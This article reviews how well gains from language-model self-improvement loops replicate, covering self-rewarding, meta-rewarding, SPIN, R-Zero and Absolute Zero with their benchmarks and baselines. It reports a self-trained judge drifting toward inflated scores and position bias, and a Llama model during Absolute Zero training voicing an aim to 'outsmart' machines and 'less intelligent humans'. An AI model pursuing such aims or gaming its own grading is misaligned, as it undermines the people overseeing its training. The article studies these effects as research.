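# How well the self-improvement gains of language models replicate on other models and tasks

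## Self-improvement loops and what counts as a replication

A self-improvement loop is a training procedure in which a language model learns from data or scores that it produced itself, usually over several rounds. More commonly, people refine a model by writing good answers for it to imitate or by marking the better of two of its answers. Their time is expensive, and their judgments may carry less information once the model is about as good at the task as they are. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) gives both as reasons for the interest in loops. Its definition requires that no person annotate or correct anything while the loop runs, and that each round build on the results of the one before. A second model or a checking program may still take part.

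Since 2024, many papers have reported gains from self-improvement loops. Most of the first reports covered one or two models and a few benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions). Such gains may come from the method or from something peculiar to the model, the benchmark or the scoring, and researchers can distinguish these causes only through later runs.

### One round of the loop

In each round, the model answers every prompt in a batch several times, with some randomness so that the answers differ. The answers are scored, and a training step adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The adjusted model then starts the next round. Methods differ most in how they score the answers. The model can grade its own answers, the most frequent answer can serve as a pseudo-label, which is treated as correct without any check, or a program can compare each answer with a known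 solution.

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) first trained Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, on a small set of human-written examples, then ran a self-grading loop on it. For each new prompt, the model wrote four answers and scored each from 0 to 5 under a written rubric. Because the scores varied between gradings, the researchers averaged three. They then paired the best and worst answers, discarding the pair if the scores were tied. The first pass produced 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942. A separate, fixed model wrote the new prompts, so even this loop had a part that did not improve.

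The form of the score decides the training method. Pairs of better and worse answers suit preference training, and numerical scores suit reinforcement learning.

### Two ways to train on scores

Preference training usually means Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced. Earlier methods fitted a separate reward model to people's preferences and then trained the language model against it. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the reward can be written in terms of the language model's own probabilities, so the separate model drops out. Training minimises

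$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big)\big], \qquad s(y) = \beta \log \frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}$$

In this formula, $y_w$ is the winning answer to a prompt and $y_l$ is the losing one. The probability of an answer is $p(y)$ under the model in training and $p_0(y)$ under a frozen reference copy. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how closely the model must stay to the frozen copy. The quantity $s(y)$ measures how much more likely an answer has become since training began. The loss falls as the winning answer becomes more likely relative to the losing one, and pairs that the model still ranks wrongly affect it most. The formula has no term for the quality of the winning answer, so if the judge picked winners for their length, DPO trains the model to write longer answers.

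Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It samples a group of $G$ answers to the same question (64 in that paper), scores each, and converts the score $r_i$ into an advantage, its distance from the group average in standard deviations:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

In the form that *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026) writes out, training then maximises

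$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t}\Big\{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\Big\}\right]$$

The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ compares the current probability of token $t$ (a word or piece of a word) in answer $o_i$ with its probability when the model sampled it. Clipping removes the incentive to move that ratio outside a narrow range, and the last term penalises drift from a reference model. Training makes answers that score above their group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely.

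Suppose a model trained with GRPO gives eight answers to a question, and right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0. If two are right, each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is right, it gets 2.65. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias, since questions that a model nearly always passes or nearly always fails yield larger advantages. If all eight answers get the same score, every advantage is zero and, as *RePO* (2025) points out, the learning signal fades. So even with correct code, a GRPO recipe that works on a model that solves a third of its training problems can stall on a weaker one that solves none.

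### How researchers measure the gain

The gain is the difference in test scores between the trained model and the model before the loop began. Two kinds of test measure it.

In the first kind, a language model judges open-ended answers. AlpacaEval reports a win rate, which is the share of its 805 instructions on which the judge prefers the model's answer to a reference answer. Models can raise that rate by writing longer answers, so *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a version that corrects for length, which papers now commonly report as AlpacaEval 2. According to *RainbowPO* (2024), the correction raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models, from 0.93 to 0.98. Arena-Hard uses similar comparisons on 500 harder prompts from real users. MT-Bench poses questions over several turns, and the judge grades the answers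 out of 10.

Verifiable tasks need no judge, because a program can check the result. GSM8K consists of school-level word problems and MATH-500 of 500 competition problems. AIME is an American mathematics contest with 30 problems a year across its two papers, and HumanEval has 164 problems that each require a short Python function that passes tests. Scores on such tasks can still vary between runs. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed. They found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, with the largest on small tests such as AIME, where one problem is worth more than three points.

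Scores on these tasks usually take the form of pass@1, the chance that a single sampled answer is correct. The related pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is. To estimate it for a problem, researchers draw $n$ answers, count the $c$ correct ones and compute, in the formula that *The Flexibility Trap* (2026) gives,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

If two out of ten answers are correct, pass@1 is 0.20 and pass@5 is 0.78. The gap can also be large on real tests. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that one model scored 0.433 on MATH-500 with one try and 0.840 with 64.

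The distinction matters because a loop can raise pass@1 by making a model more consistent on problems it could already solve sometimes. *DeepSeekMath* reported this pattern: reinforcement learning improved the accuracy of majority votes but left pass@k unchanged. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) therefore uses pass@k to estimate which problems a model can solve at all. At very large $k$, however, a model can score well by luck. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) describes a probability task with only 30 possible answers, on which an untrained model reached a perfect score given 8,192 tries.

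### Five kinds of re-run

A re-run is any later run of a published method, on the same model or a different one. The conclusions it can support depend on what changed from the original run.

Repeating the same recipe on the same model tests whether the original result was real or came from a lucky seed, a bug or an unreported ingredient. Success answers only that question, and failure is harder to interpret. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty et al., 2026) re-ran five methods for making models more accurate about facts, and none reproduced in full. For one of them, FactAlign, the originally released checkpoint (a saved copy of the trained weights) beat its base model by 2.68 points, while a fresh training run ended 2.64 points below its baseline. The fresh run lacked part of the training data, and the original FactAlign work had also found no gain without that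 data. Testing a released checkpoint can confirm its score, but testing the recipe requires retraining. For another method, FactGRPO, the re-run used a tenth of the published training, so its failure is weak evidence about the full version.

Repeating a self-improvement method on a different starting model tests whether the gain depends on the original model. Success on a model from another developer, trained on different data, is stronger evidence than success on a larger model from the same family. Failure can mean that the method exploited a quirk of the original model, or that the new model is too weak or too strong to learn from the scores. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) attributes several surprising results in reinforcement learning, such as one training example working as well as a whole dataset, to how well the model already matched the task.

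Replicating a gain on a new task can mean training on that task or only testing on it. Testing alone shows whether the model learned something general. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a small Qwen model on GSM8K and then tested it on code. In the simplest variant, HumanEval rose from 44.5 to 48.4, but MBPP, another set of short programming problems, moved only from 33.4 to 33.7, well within the spread between seeds, so only HumanEval suggests transfer. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, found that methods with strong benchmark scores performed poorly when the type or difficulty of the problems shifted. If the loop instead trains on the new task and fails, the problem is more likely to be the source of the scores, which may work for arithmetic but not for essays.

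Running more rounds tests whether gains accumulate, which distinguishes a loop from a one-off boost. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter maths model's score rose from 45.3 to 50.6 by the third round, after which further rounds added little or did harm. The early gain is still valid, but it can't be extrapolated to later rounds.

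The easiest way to re-run a self-improvement result is to keep the trained weights and change the evaluator, which can mean the judge, the reference answers or the rule for extracting a final answer from the text. If the gain disappears, it came at least partly from the first evaluator's preferences or from errors in its scoring. Even if the gain remains, it has been shown on only one model.

Many re-runs change several of these at once. Amatya and colleagues also trained the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with each of the five methods and compared the results on four common datasets. Apart from two cases with long answers, no method did significantly better than the untrained model. This comparison helps anyone choosing a method, but it doesn't show whether the model, the tasks or the scoring made the published gains disappear. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement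 Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports reproductions that separate the effects of sampling budget, judge, prompt template and dataset version, which takes more work.

### Why most re-runs are somebody's baseline

Few researchers publish a re-run of an existing method for its own sake, because training costs money and conferences favour new methods. Old methods mostly reappear as baselines in papers that have to show a new method beats them. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) notes that researchers have a lot of freedom in these comparisons, since they pick the competitors, usually score them themselves and decide which benchmarks to report. It cites an audit by McGreivy and Hakim, which found that 60 of 76 papers claiming to solve differential equations faster with machine learning had understated the performance of the conventional methods.

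All of this can happen without bad faith. Authors may try dozens of settings for their own method but run the older one only once, with settings that suited a different model. They may also report the best checkpoint for their own method and the last one for the baseline. Yuan and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 200 steps and used another model, Claude 2, to compare successive checkpoints on 253 validation prompts and decide when to stop. A re-run that skips this step tests a weaker method. Copying the older paper's numbers avoids undertraining the baseline, but those numbers may have been computed with a different prompt template or answer checker.

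*SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) shows how widely faulty baselines can distort reported gains. Mixed-policy methods blend imitation of expert solutions with reinforcement learning. Papers on these methods reported beating the standard sequence, which is supervised fine-tuning (training on written-out solutions) followed by reinforcement learning. However, two bugs in widely used training software had weakened the fine-tuning baseline. The worse bug applied only the first slice of each batch of data. Fixing both raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B after fine-tuning alone from 48.3 to 54.0. One mixed-policy paper had taken its baseline figures from an earlier paper affected by the bugs. Another had trained its baseline at a tenth of the usual learning rate, and better settings cut its margin from 7.6 points to 2.1.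 The corrected standard sequence averaged 57.0 on maths, against 53.2 for the best of the five mixed-policy methods.

Limozin and colleagues faced the same difficulty in reverse. LUFFY, one of the five, averaged 46.3 in their re-run and 50.1 in the original paper. Their conclusion holds with either number, but a reader who saw only the re-run would rate LUFFY lower than the original results warrant.

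Shared authorship makes a replication less independent. The paper that introduced meta-rewarding, which also trains the model's judging, uses self-rewarding as its baseline and shares several authors with Yuan and colleagues. These researchers presumably ran self-rewarding correctly, but they also brought much of the same outlook and practice to it, so an error in the first study could easily carry over to the second.

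Comparisons with a new method are usually biased against the old one, so an old method's success as a baseline is stronger evidence than its failure. A failure may be due to poor tuning, but researchers presenting a rival method have no reason to exaggerate the old method's improvement over the starting model. The exception is when the starting model's own score is too low, which inflates the gains of both methods. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found understated starting scores in most of the seven reinforcement learning papers they examined. *Big Claims, Small Margins* (2026), on language models for graph data, recommends giving baselines the same tuning budget as the new method, choosing checkpoints on validation data only and marking copied numbers.

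### When 10 points become 2

Even a clean re-run leaves room for argument about the result. Take three invented cases, with the same loop on three models and a test of 500 problems:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 40% | 88% | 40% |
| After the loop | 50% | 90% | 42% |
| Gain in points | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Relative gain | 25% | 2.3% | 5% |
| Share of errors removed | 17% | 17% | 3% |
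| 95% interval for the gain, in points | 3.9 to 16.1 | −1.9 to 5.9 | −4.1 to 8.1 |

If a self-improvement loop raises model A's accuracy from 40% to 50% and model B's from 88% to 90%, whether A's gain replicated on B depends on the measure. B's gain is a fifth of A's in percentage points and less than a tenth of A's as a relative gain. But the loop removed a sixth of the errors in both models, so by that measure the gain replicated exactly. If model C goes from 40% to 42%, it gains the same two points as B, but it had as much room to improve as A and the loop removed only a thirtieth of its errors. Most people would call C a failure to replicate on any of these measures.

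The intervals make both verdicts less certain. B's result is compatible with no gain, but also with more than half of A's gain in points, so it does not show that the loop fails on B. The intervals assume one answer per problem and treat the before and after scores as independent. Comparing the scores problem by problem usually narrows them. The intervals also leave out variation between training runs, which repeating the training would measure. On a test of 30 problems, the size of AIME, A's ten-point gain would have an interval from about −15 to 35 points. Distinguishing B's two-point gain from zero under the same assumptions would take about 1,900 problems, more than the GSM8K test set contains.

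## The original reports and the models they were tested on

Self-rewarding, self-play fine-tuning and meta-rewarding were introduced in 2024 to improve general-purpose assistants. TTRL, Absolute Zero and R-Zero followed in 2025 and train models on problems with definite answers. The original papers already give some evidence of how far their gains extend. Some report results for more than one model family, and one continues the self-improvement loop until performance falls.

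### Grades from the model itself

Self-rewarding depends on the prompt that asks the model to grade an answer. The prompt that Yuan and colleagues settled on awards points cumulatively. An answer gets one point for relevance, a second for covering a substantial part of the question and a third for dealing usefully with its basic elements. It gets a fourth for being direct, well organised and written in the manner of an AI assistant, and a fifth for expert quality with nothing superfluous. The wording of the prompt greatly affected how often the model agreed with people's rankings of several answers to the same question. With this prompt, a model trained only on ordinary instructions put pairs of answers in the human order 65.1% of the time. With another five-point prompt, which described the grades as multiple-choice options, the figure was 26.6%.

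Only two of the paper's three iterations are rounds of the loop. The first iteration was supervised fine-tuning of Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. In the next two, the model graded its own answers and trained on the best and worst of every four. Without the grading examples, the scores bunched at 4, and ties left only 541 usable pairs in the first round, compared with 3,964 with them. The resulting models improved, but lagged far behind those trained with the grading examples.

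On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, the win rate rose from 9.94% before the loop to 15.38% after one round and 20.44% after two. The final model ranked above Claude 2 and one version of GPT-4 on the early 2024 leaderboard. However, the average answer also grew from 1,092 to 2,552 characters, and these win rates are not corrected for length. The researchers also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written which, and preferred the later models. This gives the result some support, although people can favour long answers too.

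The win rates make the improvement look broader than it was. The MT-Bench score rose from 6.78 to 7.25, with smaller gains in maths, code and reasoning than in other categories. Scores fell from 60.3 to 57.7 on GSM8K and from 57.5 to 53.1 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Yuan and colleagues concluded that their method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has. They called the results preliminary because they had run the loop in only one setting.

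"Self-Rewarding Language Models" also reported that the model became a better judge. Training on supervised grading examples raised its agreement with human rankings from 65.1% to 78.7%, and the self-rewarding loop then raised it to 81.7%. The loop itself therefore did little for the model's judging, a weakness that meta-rewarding was designed to fix.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) describes a loop that trains a model both to answer prompts and to grade answers. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the grading examples from the self-rewarding work, then ran four rounds of 5,000 prompts each. In every round, the model wrote seven answers to each prompt and graded each answer eleven times with the same five-point grading prompt. Each answer's score was the average of its eleven grades.

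To keep answers from growing longer, the researchers chose the shortest answer near the top score as the winner and the longest near the bottom score as the loser, rather than simply pairing the best answer with the worst. A parameter $\rho$ sets the width of both score bands. If the scores for a prompt run from 3.8 to 4.8 and $\rho$ is 0.4, the winner is the shortest answer scoring at least 4.4 and the loser is the longest scoring at most 4.2. The average length stayed close to 2,000 characters throughout.

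A second set of pairs trains the judging. For each prompt, the researchers picked the answer whose eleven grades varied most. The same model then acted as a meta-judge, which reads two of the gradings, with their reasoning, and chooses the more accurate one. It compared every pair in both orders, because models often favour a text for its position. If gradings in first place won more often overall, a win from first place counted for less. An Elo calculation, like the one that rates chess players, then turned these results into a rating $\varepsilon$ for each grading, by maximising

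$$\sum_{m,n} B_{mn}\,\log\frac{e^{\varepsilon_m-\varepsilon_n}}{1+e^{\varepsilon_m-\varepsilon_n}}$$

Here $B_{mn}$ is the weighted count of grading $m$'s wins over grading $n$. The fraction is the predicted chance that $m$ beats $n$, which depends only on the gap between their ratings. A gap of 1 gives a 73% chance. The highest- and lowest-rated gradings formed a preference pair, unless the highest-rated one was too long. The model was trained with DPO on pairs of answers and pairs of gradings together.

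From Llama-3-8B-Instruct as Meta released it to the final model, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 22.9% to 39.4%, and the Arena-Hard score rose from 20.6% to 29.1%. Fine-tuning on grading examples before the loop had already raised the scores to 25.5% and 24.2%, so the four rounds added 14.0 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.9 on Arena-Hard, where the 95% intervals extend about two points either way. A self-rewarding run with the same length control reached 35.5% on AlpacaEval 2, so the meta-judge accounts for only part of the gain.

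### The drifting meta-judge

The meta-judge got worse during training. When two gradings gave different scores, it preferred the one with the higher score 63.0% of the time in the first round and 97.7% in the second. When the scores were equal, it chose the grading presented first 47.8% of the time in the first round and 87.8% in the second.

Pairs of this kind teach a judge to give high marks, whether or not the answer deserves them. The researchers had the judge grade a set of answers from the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct after each round, and its mean score for them rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5 in two rounds. The loop learns only from differences between scores, so it learns little from a judge that gives nearly everything a 5. Some differences remained because the judge also began to give marks such as 4.75 and 4.9, which broke the instruction to use whole numbers but still separated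 good answers from slightly better ones.

The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds. They wrote that its position bias had hindered further improvement in the third. Rounds three and four trained only on pairs of answers, so they were self-rewarding with length control, using a judge that meta-rewarding had altered. Those two rounds contributed 6.8 of the 14.0 points gained on AlpacaEval 2. So even the original paper doesn't show that a model can keep improving its own judging over many rounds.

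The model's improvement as a judge was also modest on independent checks. On pairs of answers for which GPT-4 had a consistent preference, the model agreed with GPT-4 56.0% of the time before any training and 57.4% at the end, where guessing would give 50%. On pairs that the model had picked as its best and worst answers, agreement rose from 55.8% to 64.5%. Agreement with human rankings improved at first, but the gain did not last through the later rounds.

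### A fixed set of answers to catch up with

SPIN avoids the problem of a drifting judge by having no judge. It needs a dataset of prompts with good answers, on which the model has already had supervised training. In each round, the model writes its own answer to every prompt, and training teaches it to prefer the dataset's answer. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, minimise

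$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(\lambda\log\frac{p(y)}{p_t(y)}-\lambda\log\frac{p(y')}{p_t(y')}\right)\right],\qquad \ell(z)=\log(1+e^{-z})$$

In this formula, $y$ is the dataset's answer, $y'$ is the model's own, and $p_t$ is the model at the start of the round. Since $\log(1+e^{-z})$ equals $-\log\sigma(z)$, this is the DPO loss with the dataset's answer always preferred, so nobody has to compare answers. After each round, the new model becomes the frozen reference and generates the next round's rejected answers.

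Chen and colleagues proved that, with a suitable $\lambda$, the process comes to rest only when the model's answers follow the same distribution as the dataset's. Under idealised conditions, one round takes the model to

$$p_{t+1}(y)\;\propto\;p_t(y)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y)}{p_t(y)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

The update favours answers that are more common in the dataset than in the model's output. Once the two distributions match, the update changes nothing. The researchers acknowledge that this limits the method, since training can bring the model up to the level of its dataset but does not push it further.

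"Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models" describes its dataset's answers as human, but the experiment used UltraChat, a collection of dialogues produced with OpenAI's models. The experiment therefore measured how closely a small model could approach the answers of a stronger one. The gain is no less real, but the method looks more like imitation than the name "self-play" implies.

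The starting model was zephyr-7b-sft-full, a version of Mistral-7B that Hugging Face had fine-tuned on 200,000 UltraChat dialogues. Chen and colleagues trained it with SPIN on 50,000 of the prompts. Its average score on the six automatic tests of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard rose from 58.14 to 60.80 after the first round, and to 62.12, 62.97 and 63.16 after the next three. More supervised training on the UltraChat data lowered the average to 57.23, so the gain did not come merely from more exposure to the answers. A related model trained with DPO on about 62,000 comparisons by GPT-4 averaged 61.31, which SPIN passed in its second round.

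Two of the six tests accounted for more than three quarters of the gain. GSM8K rose by 12.2 points and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, rose by 11.2. MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, fell by 0.9. A re-run with a different mix of tests could therefore produce a much larger or smaller average gain without contradicting the original result.

The gains may have shrunk partly because Chen and colleagues changed the training settings. They cut the learning rate to a fifth for the last two rounds and raised $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 5 for the last, and both changes make each step smaller. They interpret the shrinking gains as convergence towards the ceiling, but the final gain of 0.19 points is little evidence of what another full-sized step would have done.

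### Majority votes as labels

When a problem has a definite answer, a model can score itself without a rubric or a dataset of good answers. *TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, uses the model's majority vote as the pseudo-label for each unlabelled test problem. For final answers $a_1,\dots,a_N$, the pseudo-label and the rewards are, as *TTVS* (2026) writes them out,

$$y^*=\underset{a}{\operatorname{argmax}}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{I}(a_i=a),\qquad r_i=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a_i=y^*\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

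Suppose six of ten answers are 12, three are 15 and one is 20. The most common answer, 12, becomes the pseudo-label. Under GRPO, each answer of 12 gets an advantage of 0.82, and each other answer gets −1.22. If 12 is right, the model becomes more consistent. If 15 is right, training pushes the model away from it, and 12 wins the next vote by a wider margin. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this failure, in which a popular wrong answer gains votes with each round.

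*TTRL* reports that its trained model is more accurate than the majority vote it was trained on, and nearly as accurate as a model trained on the same problems with the correct answers. This is possible partly because a wrong label can still give many wrong answers the correct reward. If ten answers are all wrong, and three of them match while the other seven all differ, the three set the label but the seven still correctly get zero. The model also votes again as it improves, so the labels can improve too. But the method is not dependable. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites later work that documents failures and collapses, and notes that there is no formal account yet of when such labels are reliable.

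TTRL still needs somebody to supply the problems. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, removed that need by making two copies of one model, a questioner and a solver. The questioner writes maths problems. The solver answers each one ten times and so supplies a pseudo-label. If a share $\hat p$ of the answers match it, the questioner's reward is

$$1-2\left|\hat p-\tfrac12\right|$$

minus a penalty for problems that resemble others in the same batch. The reward is highest when half of the solver's answers agree and zero when they all do. This choice has a theoretical motive. With rewards of 0 and 1, the variance is $\hat p(1-\hat p)$, which peaks at one half, and a larger variance means that the solver has more to learn from the problem.

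In each round, the questioner trains for five steps against a frozen solver. It then writes 8,000 candidate problems, and a filter keeps those on which between three and seven of the ten answers agree. The solver trains on these with GRPO for 15 steps, earning a reward of 1 for each answer that matches the pseudo-label. Huang and colleagues ran three rounds for their main results.

Low agreement can mean that a problem is hard, ambiguous or unanswerable, and R-Zero has only the vote to tell these apart. Huang and colleagues compared samples of the pseudo-labels with GPT-4o's answers, which they assumed to be correct. The share that matched fell from 79% in the first round to 69% in the second and 63% in the third. The problems were getting harder, as intended. The solver from the first round got 59% of the first round's problems right and 47% of the third's.

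By this count, more than a third of the labels in the third round were wrong. Yet Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 49.9 on seven maths tests after training with R-Zero, nearly as high as the 50.6 it averaged after training on a human-labelled dataset. For this model, at least, correct labels can't have been the main source of the gain.

The gains did not accumulate for long. A 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked after the first round, and Qwen3-4B-Base improved for three rounds and then dropped sharply in the fourth. Inaccurate labels, which Huang and colleagues first suspected, do not seem to fully explain the declines. On another sample, checked by Google's Gemini, the smallest model began to decline when 71% of its labels were right, while the 4B model was still improving with 49%. Huang and colleagues suggest that training only on its own output may also reduce a model's diversity or amplify its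 biases. When the questioner and solver shared one set of weights, performance peaked after one round and the labels were less accurate throughout.

### Tasks that Python can check

Running code removes most of the doubt about whether labels are correct. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used a single model as both questioner and solver, and built every task from a short Python program, an input and an output. For two of the three task types, the questioner writes a program and an input, and Python runs the program to produce the output. The solver then has to predict the output or find an input that leads to it. For the third type, the questioner writes new inputs for an existing program, and the solver has to reconstruct the program from a short description and half of the input-output pairs. Python checks each solution by running it, and for the third type it uses the hidden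 pairs as tests.

The label is correct by construction as long as the program is deterministic. The system therefore runs each program twice and discards it if it crashes, gives different outputs or uses a forbidden module.

Absolute Zero's questioner gets no reward if the solver always fails or always succeeds, and otherwise gets one minus the solver's success rate. This formula favours the hardest tasks that are still solvable, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as a preference for moderate difficulty. They estimate the success rate from eight attempts, so the reward is 0.875 for a task with one success, 0.5 for four and 0.125 for seven. R-Zero's reward would be highest at four. Absolute Zero can favour harder tasks because its labels do not depend on the solver, whereas a label chosen by vote would be nearly useless if only one answer in eight supported it.

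Training ran for 500 steps, starting from one program that returns its input unchanged. The evaluation covered three code and six maths benchmarks, with one answer per problem, and the overall score is the average of the code and maths averages. The 7B version of Qwen2.5-Coder, a Qwen model specialised for programming, improved from 40.2 to 50.4 overall. Its code average rose by 5.0 points and its maths average by 15.2, although all of its training tasks were about code.

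According to the Absolute Zero paper, its model outperformed others trained on tens of thousands of human-curated examples. The best of those, Open-Reasoner-Zero, scored 48.6. But Open-Reasoner-Zero started from plain Qwen2.5-7B, and Absolute Zero scored only 46.8 when it started from the same model, so which method scored higher depended on the starting model.

Most of the gain came from practice on tasks with reliable answers rather than from teaching the model to write better tasks. With an untrained questioner, plain Qwen2.5-7B rose from 39.8 to 45.4, which is 5.6 of the 7.0 points the full method gained.

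### Gains by model family

Both papers on self-written problems tested models from Alibaba's Qwen family and models descended from Meta's Llama. The scores below are averages over code and maths for Absolute Zero, and over seven maths tests for R-Zero.

| Method | Starting model | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 35.0 | 40.7 | 5.7 |
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 40.2 | 50.4 | 10.2 |
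| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 40.1 | 53.3 | 13.2 |
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 46.8 | 7.0 |
| Absolute Zero | Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 | 19.2 | 3.2 |
| R-Zero | Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.57 | 49.93 | 7.36 |
| R-Zero | Qwen3-8B-Base | 48.64 | 53.72 | 5.08 |
| R-Zero | OctoThinker-3B | 26.64 | 29.32 | 2.68 |
| R-Zero | OctoThinker-8B | 36.41 | 38.52 | 2.11 |

Every Qwen model gained more points than every Llama-based model. Relative to their starting scores, however, Llama-3.1-8B gained more from Absolute Zero (20%) than Qwen2.5-Coder-3B did (16%). Larger Qwen models gained more from Absolute Zero, but of the two Qwen models tested with R-Zero, the larger gained less.

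Llama also gained less than Qwen from SimpleRL, which applies reinforcement learning to about 8,500 human-curated maths problems instead of self-written tasks. In the results Zhao and colleagues list, SimpleRL raised Llama-3.1-8B by 4.5 points and Qwen2.5-7B by 6.5, against 3.2 and 7.0 for Absolute Zero. Qwen therefore seems to respond better to reinforcement learning in general. During Absolute Zero training, the Llama model also produced some disturbing reasoning, including an aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues took this as a sign that self-improvement loops still need oversight.

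R-Zero was also tested on a second family, the OctoThinker models, which come from further training of Llama. Huang and colleagues chose them partly because earlier work had found that reinforcement learning worked poorly on Llama directly. R-Zero's success on OctoThinker models therefore does not show that it would work on an ordinary Llama model.

On general reasoning tests, OctoThinker-8B gained the most, rising from 11.7 to 23.0. Most of the gain came from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, where its score rose from 20.2 to 40.9. A solver that practised on problems from an untrained questioner reached 41.5. These tests require an exact match with the expected answer, so such a large gain after a little maths practice is probably partly due to the model learning to present its answers correctly.

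Papers sometimes report more than one figure for the same gain. R-Zero, by Huang and colleagues, says in its abstract that Qwen3-4B-Base gained 6.49 points on maths and 7.54 on general reasoning, but the gains calculated from its results tables are 7.36 and 4.81. For Qwen3-8B-Base on general reasoning, the gain is 5.13 points in the text, 2.52 in the table and 3.81 on the project page. A re-run that gained four points would exceed the last two figures but not the first.

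### The main claims side by side

The starting models in the table had between 3 and 70 billion parameters, and newer models now outperform all of them. The table omits TTRL because it trains its model on the test problems, without their answers, so its gain measures something different.

| Method | Starting model | Length of the loop | Source of the training signal | Evaluator | Main claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
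| Self-rewarding, January 2024 | Llama 2 70B after supervised fine-tuning | 2 rounds | The model's own grades | GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2 | Win rate from 9.9% to 20.4%, not corrected for length |
| SPIN, January 2024 | zephyr-7b-sft-full, from Mistral-7B | 4 rounds | Fixed answers from OpenAI models | Six automatic tests | Average from 58.1 to 63.2 |
| Meta-rewarding, July 2024 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 4 rounds, with judge training in 2 | The model's own grades and its comparisons between them | GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard | Length-controlled win rate from 22.9% to 39.4%, Arena-Hard from 20.6% to 29.1% |
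| Absolute Zero, May 2025 | Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Coder, 3B to 14B, and Llama-3.1-8B | 500 steps | Python | Three code and six maths benchmarks | 5.7 to 13.2 points on Qwen2.5-Coder, 3.2 on Llama |
| R-Zero, August 2025 | Qwen3-Base, 4B and 8B, and OctoThinker, 3B and 8B | 3 rounds | Majority vote | Seven maths tests, with GPT-4o matching answers to the key | 5.1 to 7.4 points on Qwen3, 2.1 to 2.7 on OctoThinker |

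## Re-runs of self-rewarding, meta-rewarding and self-play fine-tuning

Yuan and colleagues tested self-rewarding on one model, Llama 2 70B. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest later test, on five models from three developers. They trained the models with plain self-rewarding as a baseline for the variant they proposed.

The researchers fine-tuned each base model on 5,000 ordinary questions and answers and 1,871 examples of grading, then ran four rounds of self-rewarding, each with several thousand new prompts. Each round used the original five-point grading prompt, but with seven answers to each question instead of four. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after each round, and Arena-Hard scores before the first round and after the last. GPT-4o judged both benchmarks.

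| Starting model | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.99 | 3.93 | 2.74 | 2.57 | 3.37 | 1.2 to 2.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.73 | 13.29 | 17.00 | 17.54 | 19.92 | 6.3 to 8.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 19.96 | 29.42 | 33.51 | 33.14 | 35.57 | 13.0 to 38.9 |
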